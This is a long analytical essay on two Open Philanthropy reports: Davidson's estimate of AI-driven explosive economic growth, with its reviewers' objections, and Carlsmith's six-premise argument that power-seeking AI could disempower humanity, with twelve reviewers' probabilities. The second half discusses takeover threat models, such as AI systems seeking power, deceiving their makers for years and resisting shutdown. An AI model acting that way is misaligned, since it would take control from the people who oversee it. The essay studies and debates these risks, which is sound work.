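Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and most forecasters extrapolate that trend. In the best survey Davidson could find, from 2018, experts predicted on average that world income per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100. Every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that average growth would stay below 5 per cent. In two statistical models Davidson examined, explosive growth was more than 25 standard deviations from the central forecast.

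Davidson gave little weight to the 25 standard deviations. Those models assume that growth always returns to a fixed average, which rules out a lasting acceleration regardless of the data. The survey was harder to dismiss, because the experts could consider a break in the trend. Davidson called it the most compelling evidence on the conventional side. But the experts had rated their own expertise at only six out of ten, had been shown growth figures for the twentieth century alone, and had not been asked about extreme outcomes.

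### Three arguments for faster growth

Growth has accelerated before. In figures David Roodman had assembled for his own Open Philanthropy report, the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second about five hundred. Simply extending the pattern would give 30 per cent within decades, and Roodman's model, fitted to the same figures, gave a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2043.

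But Roodman's model also implied that growth should already be about 7 per cent, which is false. Davidson therefore built a cruder model that starts from the actual growth rate. Historically, the rate has risen by about 40 per cent on average each time world output doubled. If growth starts at 3 per cent a year and is multiplied by 1.4 at every doubling, it passes 30 per cent after seven doublings, which take about 76 years in total. Davidson's full version draws the increases at random from the historical record. It gave a median date of 2093 for explosive growth, with a 10 per cent chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15 per cent chance that it never happens.

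The second argument tries to explain the acceleration. For most of history a useful idea, such as a better way of farming, allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a shorter post for general readers, gives an imaginary example in which every hundred new ideas let the population double. A small population may need 3,000 years to think of a hundred ideas, the doubled population 1,000 years to think of the next hundred, and the population after that 300 years.

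Economists put this in terms of accumulable inputs, which are things the economy makes more of as it gets richer. Suppose output is K^a, where K is the stock of such inputs, and people put a fixed share s of output into making more K. Then K grows at a rate of s × K^(a−1). As K gets larger, growth slows if a is below 1, stays steady if a is 1, and keeps speeding up if a is above 1. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output, so capital and labour together give an a of about 1. Ideas push it higher, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once.

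Around 1880 people in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer. Extra output no longer led to more workers, so a fell below 1 and growth stopped accelerating, which roughly matches the figures. If AI systems could do everything that workers do, an economy could again turn its output into more labour by building more AI systems. On this theory, growth should then accelerate as it did before 1880.

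The report's argument depends heavily on whether the loop drove growth in the past. The economist Michael Kremer had compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Davidson counted this in the loop's favour but admitted that Eurasia may just have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which is a serious rival explanation when there are only five regions to compare. He also noted that most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single jump around the industrial revolution. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who reviewed the report, had studied the old data at greater length than Davidson and doubted that growth had sped up smoothly. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on Whether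 AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a commenter who had written a master's thesis on Kremer's paper sided with Garfinkel and disclosed having worked with him.

Davidson's third argument relies on the models economists use to explain growth since 1900, not on ancient data. In these models, extra machines add less and less output because there are only so many people to use them. Davidson imagines handing out a billion good laptops, then another billion, until nobody is left who would work better with a new one. If the machines include AI systems that can use the laptops, that limit goes away. Many of the standard models then predict explosive growth, often as soon as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, which means enough capital could eventually replace any worker.

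The feedback-loop and growth-model arguments share some mathematics, as Davidson pointed out, so they are not independent evidence. Both also depend on very wide automation. In the model he took most seriously on this point, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually holds back everything else.

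### Where the 10 per cent came from

Davidson's headline estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth this century. He got it by multiplying a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was about 30 per cent in the report and about 25 per cent in the summary post, and he warned that on another day he might have said anything from 15 to 60 per cent.

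The central estimate has more parts. Davidson wanted the probability that by 2080 somebody will have built a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top professional could do remotely. He took it from three places:

| Source | Weight | Chance by 2080 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.70 | 50% | 35 points |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 0.15 | 45% | 7 points |
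| Davidson's own earlier report, on the record of other technologies | 0.15 | 15% | 2 points |

That makes about 45 per cent. He then gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 75 per cent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27 per cent.

About four fifths of the AI half of the calculation comes from Cotra, whose timelines the report was supposed to check. Using Davidson's 10 or 25 per cent to support her dates therefore counts her estimate twice. The summary post has a similar problem, because it cites reports by Carlsmith and Cotra and an earlier one by Davidson to show that human-level AI this century is plausible, but the three are not independent, since Carlsmith's figure is an input to Cotra's. Davidson also thanked Cotra for "extensive guidance" on the report, though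 he didn't defer to her entirely and used 50 per cent where her best guess for 2080 was 70.

Without Cotra's framework, and with the other two sources weighted equally, the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is still 30 per cent and the chance of explosive growth about 18 per cent. Using Davidson's earlier report alone, the chance of explosive growth is about 9 per cent. The economic half of the calculation was new, and it is the half that bears on Davidson's original question. It supports a narrow claim, that 3 per cent growth is not enough reason for someone who already expects human-level AI this century to abandon that view.

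*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a LessWrong post that drew attention to the report, remarked on how sceptical Davidson seemed of explosive growth even as he argued that it was possible.

### The reviewers

Davidson thanked one group of outsiders for "helpful comments" and another for reviewing drafts "in depth". The archived copy of Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* links to eight reviews from reviewers who gave permission.

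| Reader | Position | Thanked for | Posted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Economist, Northwestern | Comments | Of the final version |
| Dietrich Vollrath | Economist, Houston | Comments | Of the final version |
| Paul Gaggl | Economist, North Carolina at Charlotte | Comments | Of the final version |
| Charles Jones | Economist, Stanford | Comments | None |
| Anton Korinek | Economist, Virginia | Review in depth | Of a draft |
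| Jakub Growiec | Economist, Warsaw | Review in depth | Of a draft |
| Philip Trammell | Economist, Oxford | Review in depth | Of a draft |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher, Oxford | Review in depth | Of a draft |
| David Roodman | Open Philanthropy | Review in depth | None |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher with links to Open Philanthropy | Review in depth | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics graduate, Columbia | Not in the list of thanks | Of the final version |

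These readers were well chosen, since several had written the literature that Davidson was using. Growiec had proved that a wide class of growth models needs a coincidence to produce steady growth, and both Joneses had worked with Aghion on the bottleneck model. The line between commenting and reviewing in depth is blurry, though. Korinek, thanked for an in-depth review, wrote that he "did not go through the entire report in detail", while Gaggl, thanked for comments, spent about seven hours on it.

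The distinction between drafts and the final version matters more, because comments on a draft can still change it. Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl and Aschenbrenner read the finished report, so their reviews could inform its readers but were unlikely to improve it.

### Jones against 30 per cent

Benjamin Jones wrote the most substantial of the sceptical reviews. He called the report balanced and clear about feedback loops, but he thought 30 per cent growth "very unlikely" and declined to give a probability.

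Jones began by questioning the argument that because growth rose tenfold, from 0.3 per cent to 3, it could perhaps rise tenfold again, to 30. He objected that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03 per cent, the historical increase is a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300 per cent growth is possible. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones argued that we know with some confidence that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and that nobody has ever seen it rise by 30.

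Davidson agreed with "the direction" of this and said it made him less inclined to rely on the argument. He still found it somewhat persuasive, because an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did would have noted that growth had only ever risen by 0.3 points and ruled out the 3 per cent that followed. He also suggested counting only rates that societies had sustained for several doublings of output, so that nobody could pick an absurdly low one.

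Jones seems to me right about the ratio, though it has a firmer base than he allowed. The near-zero rates that trouble him are for income per person, which barely grew for most of history because extra food supported a larger population. Davidson's 0.3 per cent is for total output, which did grow. But the example of the economist of 1600 is weak evidence, because we chose it knowing what came next, and many people have expected a trend to accelerate and been wrong.

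Jones next asked what growth of 30 per cent a year would mean. Output would double about every two and a half years, and after 25 years people would be 1,000 times richer (1.3 to the 25th power is closer to 700). Americans today have roughly 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starving, so those 25 years would have to deliver ten times all the material progress in human history, or seven times using the lower figure. Davidson answered that income per person understates early progress, much of which went into feeding more people, and that ten years of 30 per cent growth is more like the last hundred years squeezed into ten.

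Jones accepted the point about population but noted that a century of 30 per cent growth would multiply income by 250 billion. Explosive growth seemed more plausible to him if Davidson meant only a limited burst, "like a decade". This was a bigger concession than either man remarked on, because Davidson's appendix defines explosive growth as a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, with growth above 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement may have been about how long the growth would last.

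Adjusting to new technology also has costs. Moving from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and made stables and coachmen redundant. A technology a thousand times better than the aeroplane would make airports useless too, and airlines and pilots would resist it. Governments already struggle to deal with workers who lose their jobs at ordinary rates of change.

Davidson replied that large gains might need little rebuilding. Some people consume over $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level of consumption would multiply output by a hundred, which would take 18 years at 30 per cent annual growth. Expert AI systems could also provide legal services, therapy, coding and medical advice in any quantity, with a qualified human signing off where the law requires it, and could coach plumbers through their jobs.

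The rich are not a good example, because people who spend a million dollars a year put a lot of it into large houses, land and other people's time, and a world of eight billion such consumers would need a great deal of building. Jones had a different objection, that Davidson had changed the subject. Poor countries, he said, already fail to use existing technology, usually because of corruption, insecure property or conflict, and nobody had explained how AI would fix those problems. Davidson thought part of the gap comes from a shortage of skills, which AI could supply, since skilled migrants to poor countries still earn high salaries. He agreed that political resistance "could delay things significantly" but argued that one region that allowed automation would pull ahead, and the others would copy it or shrink in importance.

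### The bottleneck calculation

Jones cared most about bottlenecks. The things an economy does badly take up a growing share of it. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but this matters very little to the American economy because corn became cheap as farms became more productive. Agriculture once made up about half of output and now makes up a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar has improved by over 30 per cent a year for decades, while productivity growth has slowed, if anything. More self-driving cars would not get anybody across town faster, and an AI scientist that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would still have to wait for one.

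Another posted review made the same point with an example of two products. If productivity doubles every year in one and never changes in the other, overall growth eventually falls to zero, because people already have as much as they want of the cheap product and spend their money on the other. This follows from consumer demand, whatever the details of research or growth theory.

In the second round, Jones calculated that if AI did half of all the tasks in the economy and became infinitely good at them, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson repeated the calculation with what he understood to be the standard value for how easily tasks substitute for one another and got a fourfold increase.

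Both answers come from the same formula. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, making half the tasks free multiplies output by 2 to the power σ/(1−σ). With Davidson's σ of two thirds, the exponent is 2 and output rises fourfold. Jones's 50 per cent needs a σ of about 0.37. I can't say which is nearer the truth, but it makes less difference than it seems to. At 30 per cent growth a year, output takes a little over five years to rise fourfold and about a year and a half to rise by 50 per cent, after which growth falls back. Even with Davidson's value, automating half the economy doesn't meet his definition of explosive growth. He said that AI would have to keep automating the remaining tasks, and suggested that it might go on to run robots or invent ways to extend life that people would pay enormous sums for.

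Davidson and Jones mainly differ on whether an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. Davidson put the probability of one at 25 per cent and wrote that he had done "very little research" on the question. If a reader persuaded by Jones raised that to 75 per cent and kept Davidson's other estimates, the overall probability of explosive growth would drop from 27 per cent to 9, just under the floor of 10 that Davidson treated as robust.

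Davidson did not lower the figure. A copy of the report printed in 2022 still gives about 30 per cent, with the same 25 per cent for bottlenecks. Publishing the exchange let readers see that a leading specialist disagreed with the conclusion and which parts of the argument Davidson gave up, but they had to follow a link in Appendix H to find it.

Jones's position is less absolute than the review suggests. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that he still doubts 30 per cent growth but accepts that robots matching people physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth".

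### Korinek and Gaggl

Korinek reviewed a draft by answering questions that Open Philanthropy had set. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he first asked what was supposed to be growing, since national accounts measure what humans consume and invest. He imagined two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy marvellous services, which make up only a small part of their spending, while their energy bills climb. Output grows slowly on the human island but almost doubles every year on the AI island. He called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right, the most dramatic change in history might not show up in the statistic that Cotra and Davidson had chosen to define it.

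Korinek also distrusted extrapolation from growth data. The largest organisms on Earth were single cells for billions of years, then came multicellular life and eventually dinosaurs. Extending that curve would predict animals large enough to reach the Moon. He gave significant weight to the possibility that none of the historical patterns would hold in future. He was not much impressed by Davidson's complaint that theories of steady growth need a parameter to have exactly the right value, since any theory that makes predictions, including Newton's physics, restricts the world in that way.

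Davidson did change the report in response to this review, and marked where in the margins. The draft had focused on whether labour could grow with output. At Korinek's suggestion, he rewrote the argument to consider all the accumulable inputs together. He also made clearer that every growth model he used might be missing something important, and added a footnote on Korinek's idea that an AI economy might grow at 30 per cent while the human one does not.

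Gaggl was the friendliest reviewer. In his review, which Open Philanthropy posted unsigned as *Comments from reviewer*, he agreed that AI might cause explosive growth "at least for some time". He compared research to fishing ideas out of a large pond, and argued that if AI can keep catching them quickly, growth will exceed 2 per cent. On whether it would exceed 30 per cent, he wrote, "why not?" His doubts were about how long such growth could last. He assumed that no one could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly what Bill Gates's fortune grew by in a year, and calculated that the average person would reach that limit in about 46 years at 30 per cent growth, compared with 600 or more at 2 per cent. After that, it is unclear what further growth would be for. He also wondered why anyone assumed that humans would still be in charge.

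Gaggl and Jones read the same final version, and both found a burst of explosive growth lasting perhaps a decade or more easier to believe than lasting explosive growth. They still had quite different attitudes to Davidson's estimate of 30 per cent. Neither gave a probability of their own, so an outsider can't tell from the reviews how far economists as a whole were from his figure.

### The argument among economists

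In a paper first posted in 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed the case for AI raising growth about tenfold and nine objections to it, including regulation, production bottlenecks and physical limits. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. This is close to Davidson's conclusion, but it is weak independent confirmation because Open Philanthropy funded the work and Erdil and Besiroglu thanked Davidson, Shulman and Korinek, among others, for feedback.

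Open Philanthropy's own staff disagreed about explosive growth. Matt Clancy, an economist who ran its grants on innovation policy, took the sceptical side in a magazine debate with Besiroglu the same year. Like Jones, he worried about the tasks that AI cannot do and how slowly new inventions spread. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, an outside think tank, calls both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper useful thought experiments with limited methods. It cites the historian Ian Morris's remark that even a century of ordinary 3.5 per cent growth makes the economy about thirty times bigger, and that the world doesn't have the resources to do that by making more of the same things.

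Trammell and Korinek wrote the survey that academic economists are most likely to come across, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated as a working paper. For each family of published models, they work out the conditions under which AI would cause growth to explode and labour's share of income to vanish. They say they don't assess how probable these scenarios are. The University of Virginia's page on Anton Korinek lists a version dated September 2025 as invited by the *Annual Review of Economics*.

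The survey mostly influenced Davidson's report rather than the reverse, so it is not a sign that the profession had adopted his work. He cited a draft of it in 2021 as one of his sources. Economists had been publishing models of AI and growth since at least 2001, when Robin Hanson wrote one, and William Nordhaus had tested American data for signs of an approaching explosion and found few. Davidson added a threshold of 30 per cent, a deadline of 2100 and a probability. The threshold came into wider use, at least among people who argue about explosive growth. The survey, written by two of his reviewers, did not take up the probability. The clearest uses of the report itself are in work that Open Philanthropy paid for and, beyond that, in a technology newsletter and a think tank's essay.

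By 2026 the debate had moved on to particular years and calibrated models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a model that gives 50 per cent growth in 2032, and attributes this result to the assumptions that AI will soon replace human researchers and that work people want done by people hardly counts. It also reports a calibration by Tom Cunningham of METR and co-authors, who found that the returns to using AI in research are rising but are still below the level at which progress would feed on itself. They also found that, because of the bottleneck Jones described, speeding up AI research alone need not do much for the wider economy.

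In August 2026 Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, used standard data on American industry to argue in AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no further breakthroughs. That growth rate is more than three times Davidson's threshold.

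## The power-seeking AI report of 2021 and its twelve public reviews

Paul Gaggl, one of the economists who reviewed Davidson's growth report, wondered why anyone assumed that humans would still be in charge of an economy full of advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on that question, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated a probability of about 5 per cent that by 2070 AI systems would have taken power from humanity and ruined its long-term prospects.

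Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to assign a probability to each step of his argument. Twelve let it publish their answers, which range from about one in five million to more than three in four.

### The six-premise argument

Carlsmith begins by observing that planning, learning and cooperation have given humans more control over the Earth than any other species has. He thinks building agents that do these things much better than people is "playing with fire". Writers on AI risk often add that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Engineers will also have a good deal of influence over how AI turns out, which chimpanzees never had over humans.

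He argues that AI differs from other dangerous technology because it may work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that pursues an objective and understands the world well will often be more likely to succeed if it has more money and computers and if nobody can switch it off. The idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means is called instrumental convergence.

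The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model is accurate enough to show them what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to.

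He counts such a system as misaligned in practice if flawed objectives lead it to seek power in unintended ways in situations it actually encounters. Current training methods could easily produce such flaws. Developers reward a measurable proxy for what they want, and if a system optimizes hard for the proxy, it may no longer be correlated with the real aim. Training also selects systems that score well, and these need not have the objective the score is supposed to measure.

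Carlsmith then splits the route to catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The labels in the table come from the questionnaire Open Philanthropy sent reviewers.

| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
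| Alignment difficulty | Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

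Carlsmith based his timelines estimate on his own sense of AI progress, expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's other investigations, so it depends partly on Cotra's and Davidson's reports. He doubted the incentives premise because collections of narrow systems might do most of the useful work without planning or strategic awareness. He had the most trouble estimating the difficulty of alignment. Perfectly reliable systems looked very hard to build, but fifty years is a long time, developers could train hard against any power-seeking they observed, and a dangerous system would have to look good enough for somebody to release it.

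He expected smaller accidents to give warning of high-impact failures, and he thought that companies and governments would badly want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. If such failures happened anyway, he thought that "things are looking dire", though the world might still respond adequately. He admitted that he had not thought much about the catastrophe premise.

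Carlsmith warned that his 5 per cent estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and that using low or high estimates for all the premises gave anything from 1 to 40 per cent. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for example because somebody releases a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, and he would have added a percentage point or two for those. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he expected this to have distorted his judgement in ways he could not fully correct.

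In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The updated report still gives the 2021 figures for all six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

### The questionnaire

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the economics graduate who had also reviewed Davidson's report, filled in a form that shows how the reviews worked. According to Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, reviewers had to read the report, answer the questions and email their answers to "nick" at Open Philanthropy, presumably Nick Beckstead, who had guided the project. Open Philanthropy planned to show the answers to Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could write to Nick separately with comments they didn't want Carlsmith to see. They could also email or call Carlsmith while reading, which journal referees normally can't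 do with an author.

The form has twenty questions, most of which follow the report section by section. Open Philanthropy summarised each part of the reasoning, asked whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and then asked for a rough probability. A footnote explained that someone who thinks an event is less than 10 per cent likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens. The last two questions asked for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name. Open Philanthropy preferred to publish names because they give readers more context.

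Carlsmith replied within the reviews, directly below each point he was answering, and posted links to the reviews with a table of everyone's figures. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Later that year he added the forecasts of 21 superforecasters who had answered nearly the same questions.

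The report had been public for four months when Aschenbrenner dated his answers 10 August 2021, so none of the reviewers could have stopped its publication.

The form also had a weakness, because reviewers read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, and the form listed all six again just before asking for an overall figure. Aschenbrenner wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" for alignment difficulty, and also adopted Carlsmith's figures for incentives and high-impact failures. Four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly Carlsmith's 80 per cent for incentives. Some may have reached that round number independently, but the answers are probably closer to Carlsmith's, and to one another, than they would have been if the reviewers had written theirs down before reading his.

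### The twelve answers

Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, Neel Nanda works on AI safety, and Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress. Nate Soares was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mostly uses a shorter version of the argument, and his row shows his off-the-cuff figures for all six premises.

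| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no figure | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
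| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer in AI research | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
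| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

The median overall answer is 2.75 per cent, a little over half of Carlsmith's original estimate and about a quarter of his later one. The two middle answers are 2 and 3.5 per cent, so the median would stay in that range even with the economist's unpublished review included.

The reviewers disagreed more than the median suggests. Only Tarsney and Nanda came within a factor of two of Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both answered 2 per cent, though for very different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but he was nearly certain that misaligned ones would cause a trillion-dollar disaster if they did prove tempting to use. The engineer was nearly certain that APS systems would be possible and put the chance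 of such a disaster at one in ten.

Leaving out timing also raises the reviewers' estimates. Dividing each reviewer's answer by their figure for timelines gives the risk once APS systems can be built. On this measure, the median is about 10 per cent, compared with 8 for Carlsmith, and Wallace's answer is 20. So the low median comes largely from doubts about when the technology will arrive, a question that Carlsmith's report did not discuss. Forecasters have generally brought their dates forward since 2021, as Cotra did. If these reviewers did so too without changing their other answers, their median would now be above the estimate they were reviewing.

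### Would rivals keep a rogue AI in check?

Aschenbrenner expected society to correct a misaligned AI the way it corrects misaligned people. He sees humans as "depraved agents" who hold one another in check by competing. His example is China, a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, which its rivals contain. A rogue AI would appear in a world full of other AI systems, some built for cyber defence. Governments could also cut off its supply of computing power, if necessary by using the navy to intercept shipments and firing missiles at data centres.

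He thought this would fail only if one system suddenly leapt far ahead of everything else, or if many systems deceived their makers in the same way for years. He found the second hard to believe, because the American and Chinese militaries would both have to hand control to systems that then worked together despite orders to fight.

Carlsmith answered that humans compete fiercely too, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagined a world of evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, with no human institution able to keep up. Rivalry among the systems would not help people who could no longer compete. To compete, people would need aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind, which may be too hard to build. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as control of computing power, which he regarded as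 "a temporary fix if it works at all". The systems would not need to conspire, because if nobody knows how to build an aligned system, every developer will build a misaligned one.

This addresses the claim that disaster requires a single dominant AI, but not how long the temporary fix would last, a question on which Carlsmith made some concessions. If AI improves gradually, he expects complicated bargaining between people and many moderately powerful systems, which he called "a source of comfort".

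Two reviewers also drew opposite lessons from Covid about how well governments react to a scare. Aschenbrenner thought it showed that societies are far too cautious about new technology, since authorities had suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects and no country had sped up vaccine testing in 2020 by deliberately infecting volunteers. Soares called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning and predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Aschenbrenner's estimate for disempowerment was 20 per cent and Soares's was 95 per cent.

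Aschenbrenner also halved the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He reasoned that people would fight an obviously evil AI, so the values of any AI that did gain power would probably be only slightly off. For example, it might maximise GDP and neglect opera. Or its values might be better than ours, since evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about AI being indifferent to human values than about it being evil, and that a system trained to maximise clicks would not become moral by getting smarter. He suspected that they disagreed about what makes values right. If so, new facts about AI are unlikely to settle this part of the argument.

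### Does survival or catastrophe need more things to go right?

Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was low partly because he had split the argument into steps. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step roughly even odds, and the final probability for an argument with *n* steps then drifts towards 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. As an example, Soares cited the journalist Nate Silver's stage-by-stage forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination, which Trump won.

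Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but it gives the wrong answer when people do not really condition each estimate on the earlier steps. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that each of six steps towards disaster has a 95 per cent chance if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Before anything has happened, each step has a 57.5 per cent chance, and multiplying six of those gives less than 4 per cent. The correct answer is almost 37 per cent, because someone who has seen two steps happen should be about 96 per cent sure that the problem is hard, and so should expect the rest.

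Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried to check for it in an appendix, which compresses the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gets about 5. The agreement is less reassuring than it might be, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the two versions consistent. Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77. His quick answers for all six premises multiply to only 69, and he took the gap as a sign that he was making the same error himself. Kokotajlo had similar worries about the fallacy. His six answers multiply to about 44 per cent, but he gave an overall estimate of 65, which the questionnaire allowed.

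The deeper complaint concerns direction. Carlsmith's argument requires six things to go wrong before there is a catastrophe, so anyone who is unsure about all six ends up optimistic. Soares turned it round. Suppose that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these 50, 75 and 60 per cent gets a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. (He was illustrating the form of the argument, and these were not his own numbers.)

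Lifland made a related point using an analogy to board games, where good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, that would be a state in which no one is going to release a system that disempowers humanity. He thought readers who ask whether a particular system will take over tend to forget how many groups would each have to refrain from releasing such a system, year after year.

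Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He said an argument should be divided into the steps it depends on, and that nearly any story of AI catastrophe must include his premises. He thought Soares's conditions for survival were less strictly necessary, since people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare. He told Lifland that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

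Carlsmith has the stronger case on the form of the argument. If people still had an even chance of surviving when one or more of Soares's conditions failed, survival in the illustration would rise from 22.5 to about 61 per cent. But this does not settle whether Carlsmith's own numbers are high enough. He told Soares that he had thought about revising his figure for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage may mostly be worlds in which humans lose control entirely. Doubling that figure to 80 per cent would by itself raise the product above 10 per cent. Carlsmith did not explain in his May 2022 note whether this was why his estimate rose.

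### Wallace on training

Wallace suspected that engineers would not manage to build APS systems until they understood how goals work inside them. In that case, they would learn how to align these systems at the same time as they learned how to build them. He also doubted that anyone would teach such systems their goals with anything as crude as training data.

Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, in the questionnaire, gives the opposing view. With current machine learning, engineers can often get a system to perform a task, such as predicting text, long before they understand how it does so. If that continues, systems will develop dangerous abilities before engineers understand them. Carlsmith limited this argument to methods like today's and allowed that others might emerge within fifty years.

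In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel suggested that AI doing advanced engineering may consist of many separate parts, more like an institution than a mind. No single person builds a space station either. Faults might then come from how people connect the parts, and problems with training would matter less. Carlsmith thought this was important but replied that if engineers have to train the parts because they cannot program them by hand, much of the thinking will still happen inside parts that nobody understands.

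Events since 2021 count against Wallace's view of training. Companies have kept training their systems on data and have made them far more capable, but their understanding of those systems has not kept pace. Thorstad (2026), who is no alarmist, accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

### What a spread this wide can certify

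The highest of the twelve answers is almost four million times the lowest, so the reviews cannot confirm Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. They are also not much of a guide to expert opinion, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and the median of a dozen people depends on who is asked. The median was 2 per cent before Lifland and Levinstein joined.

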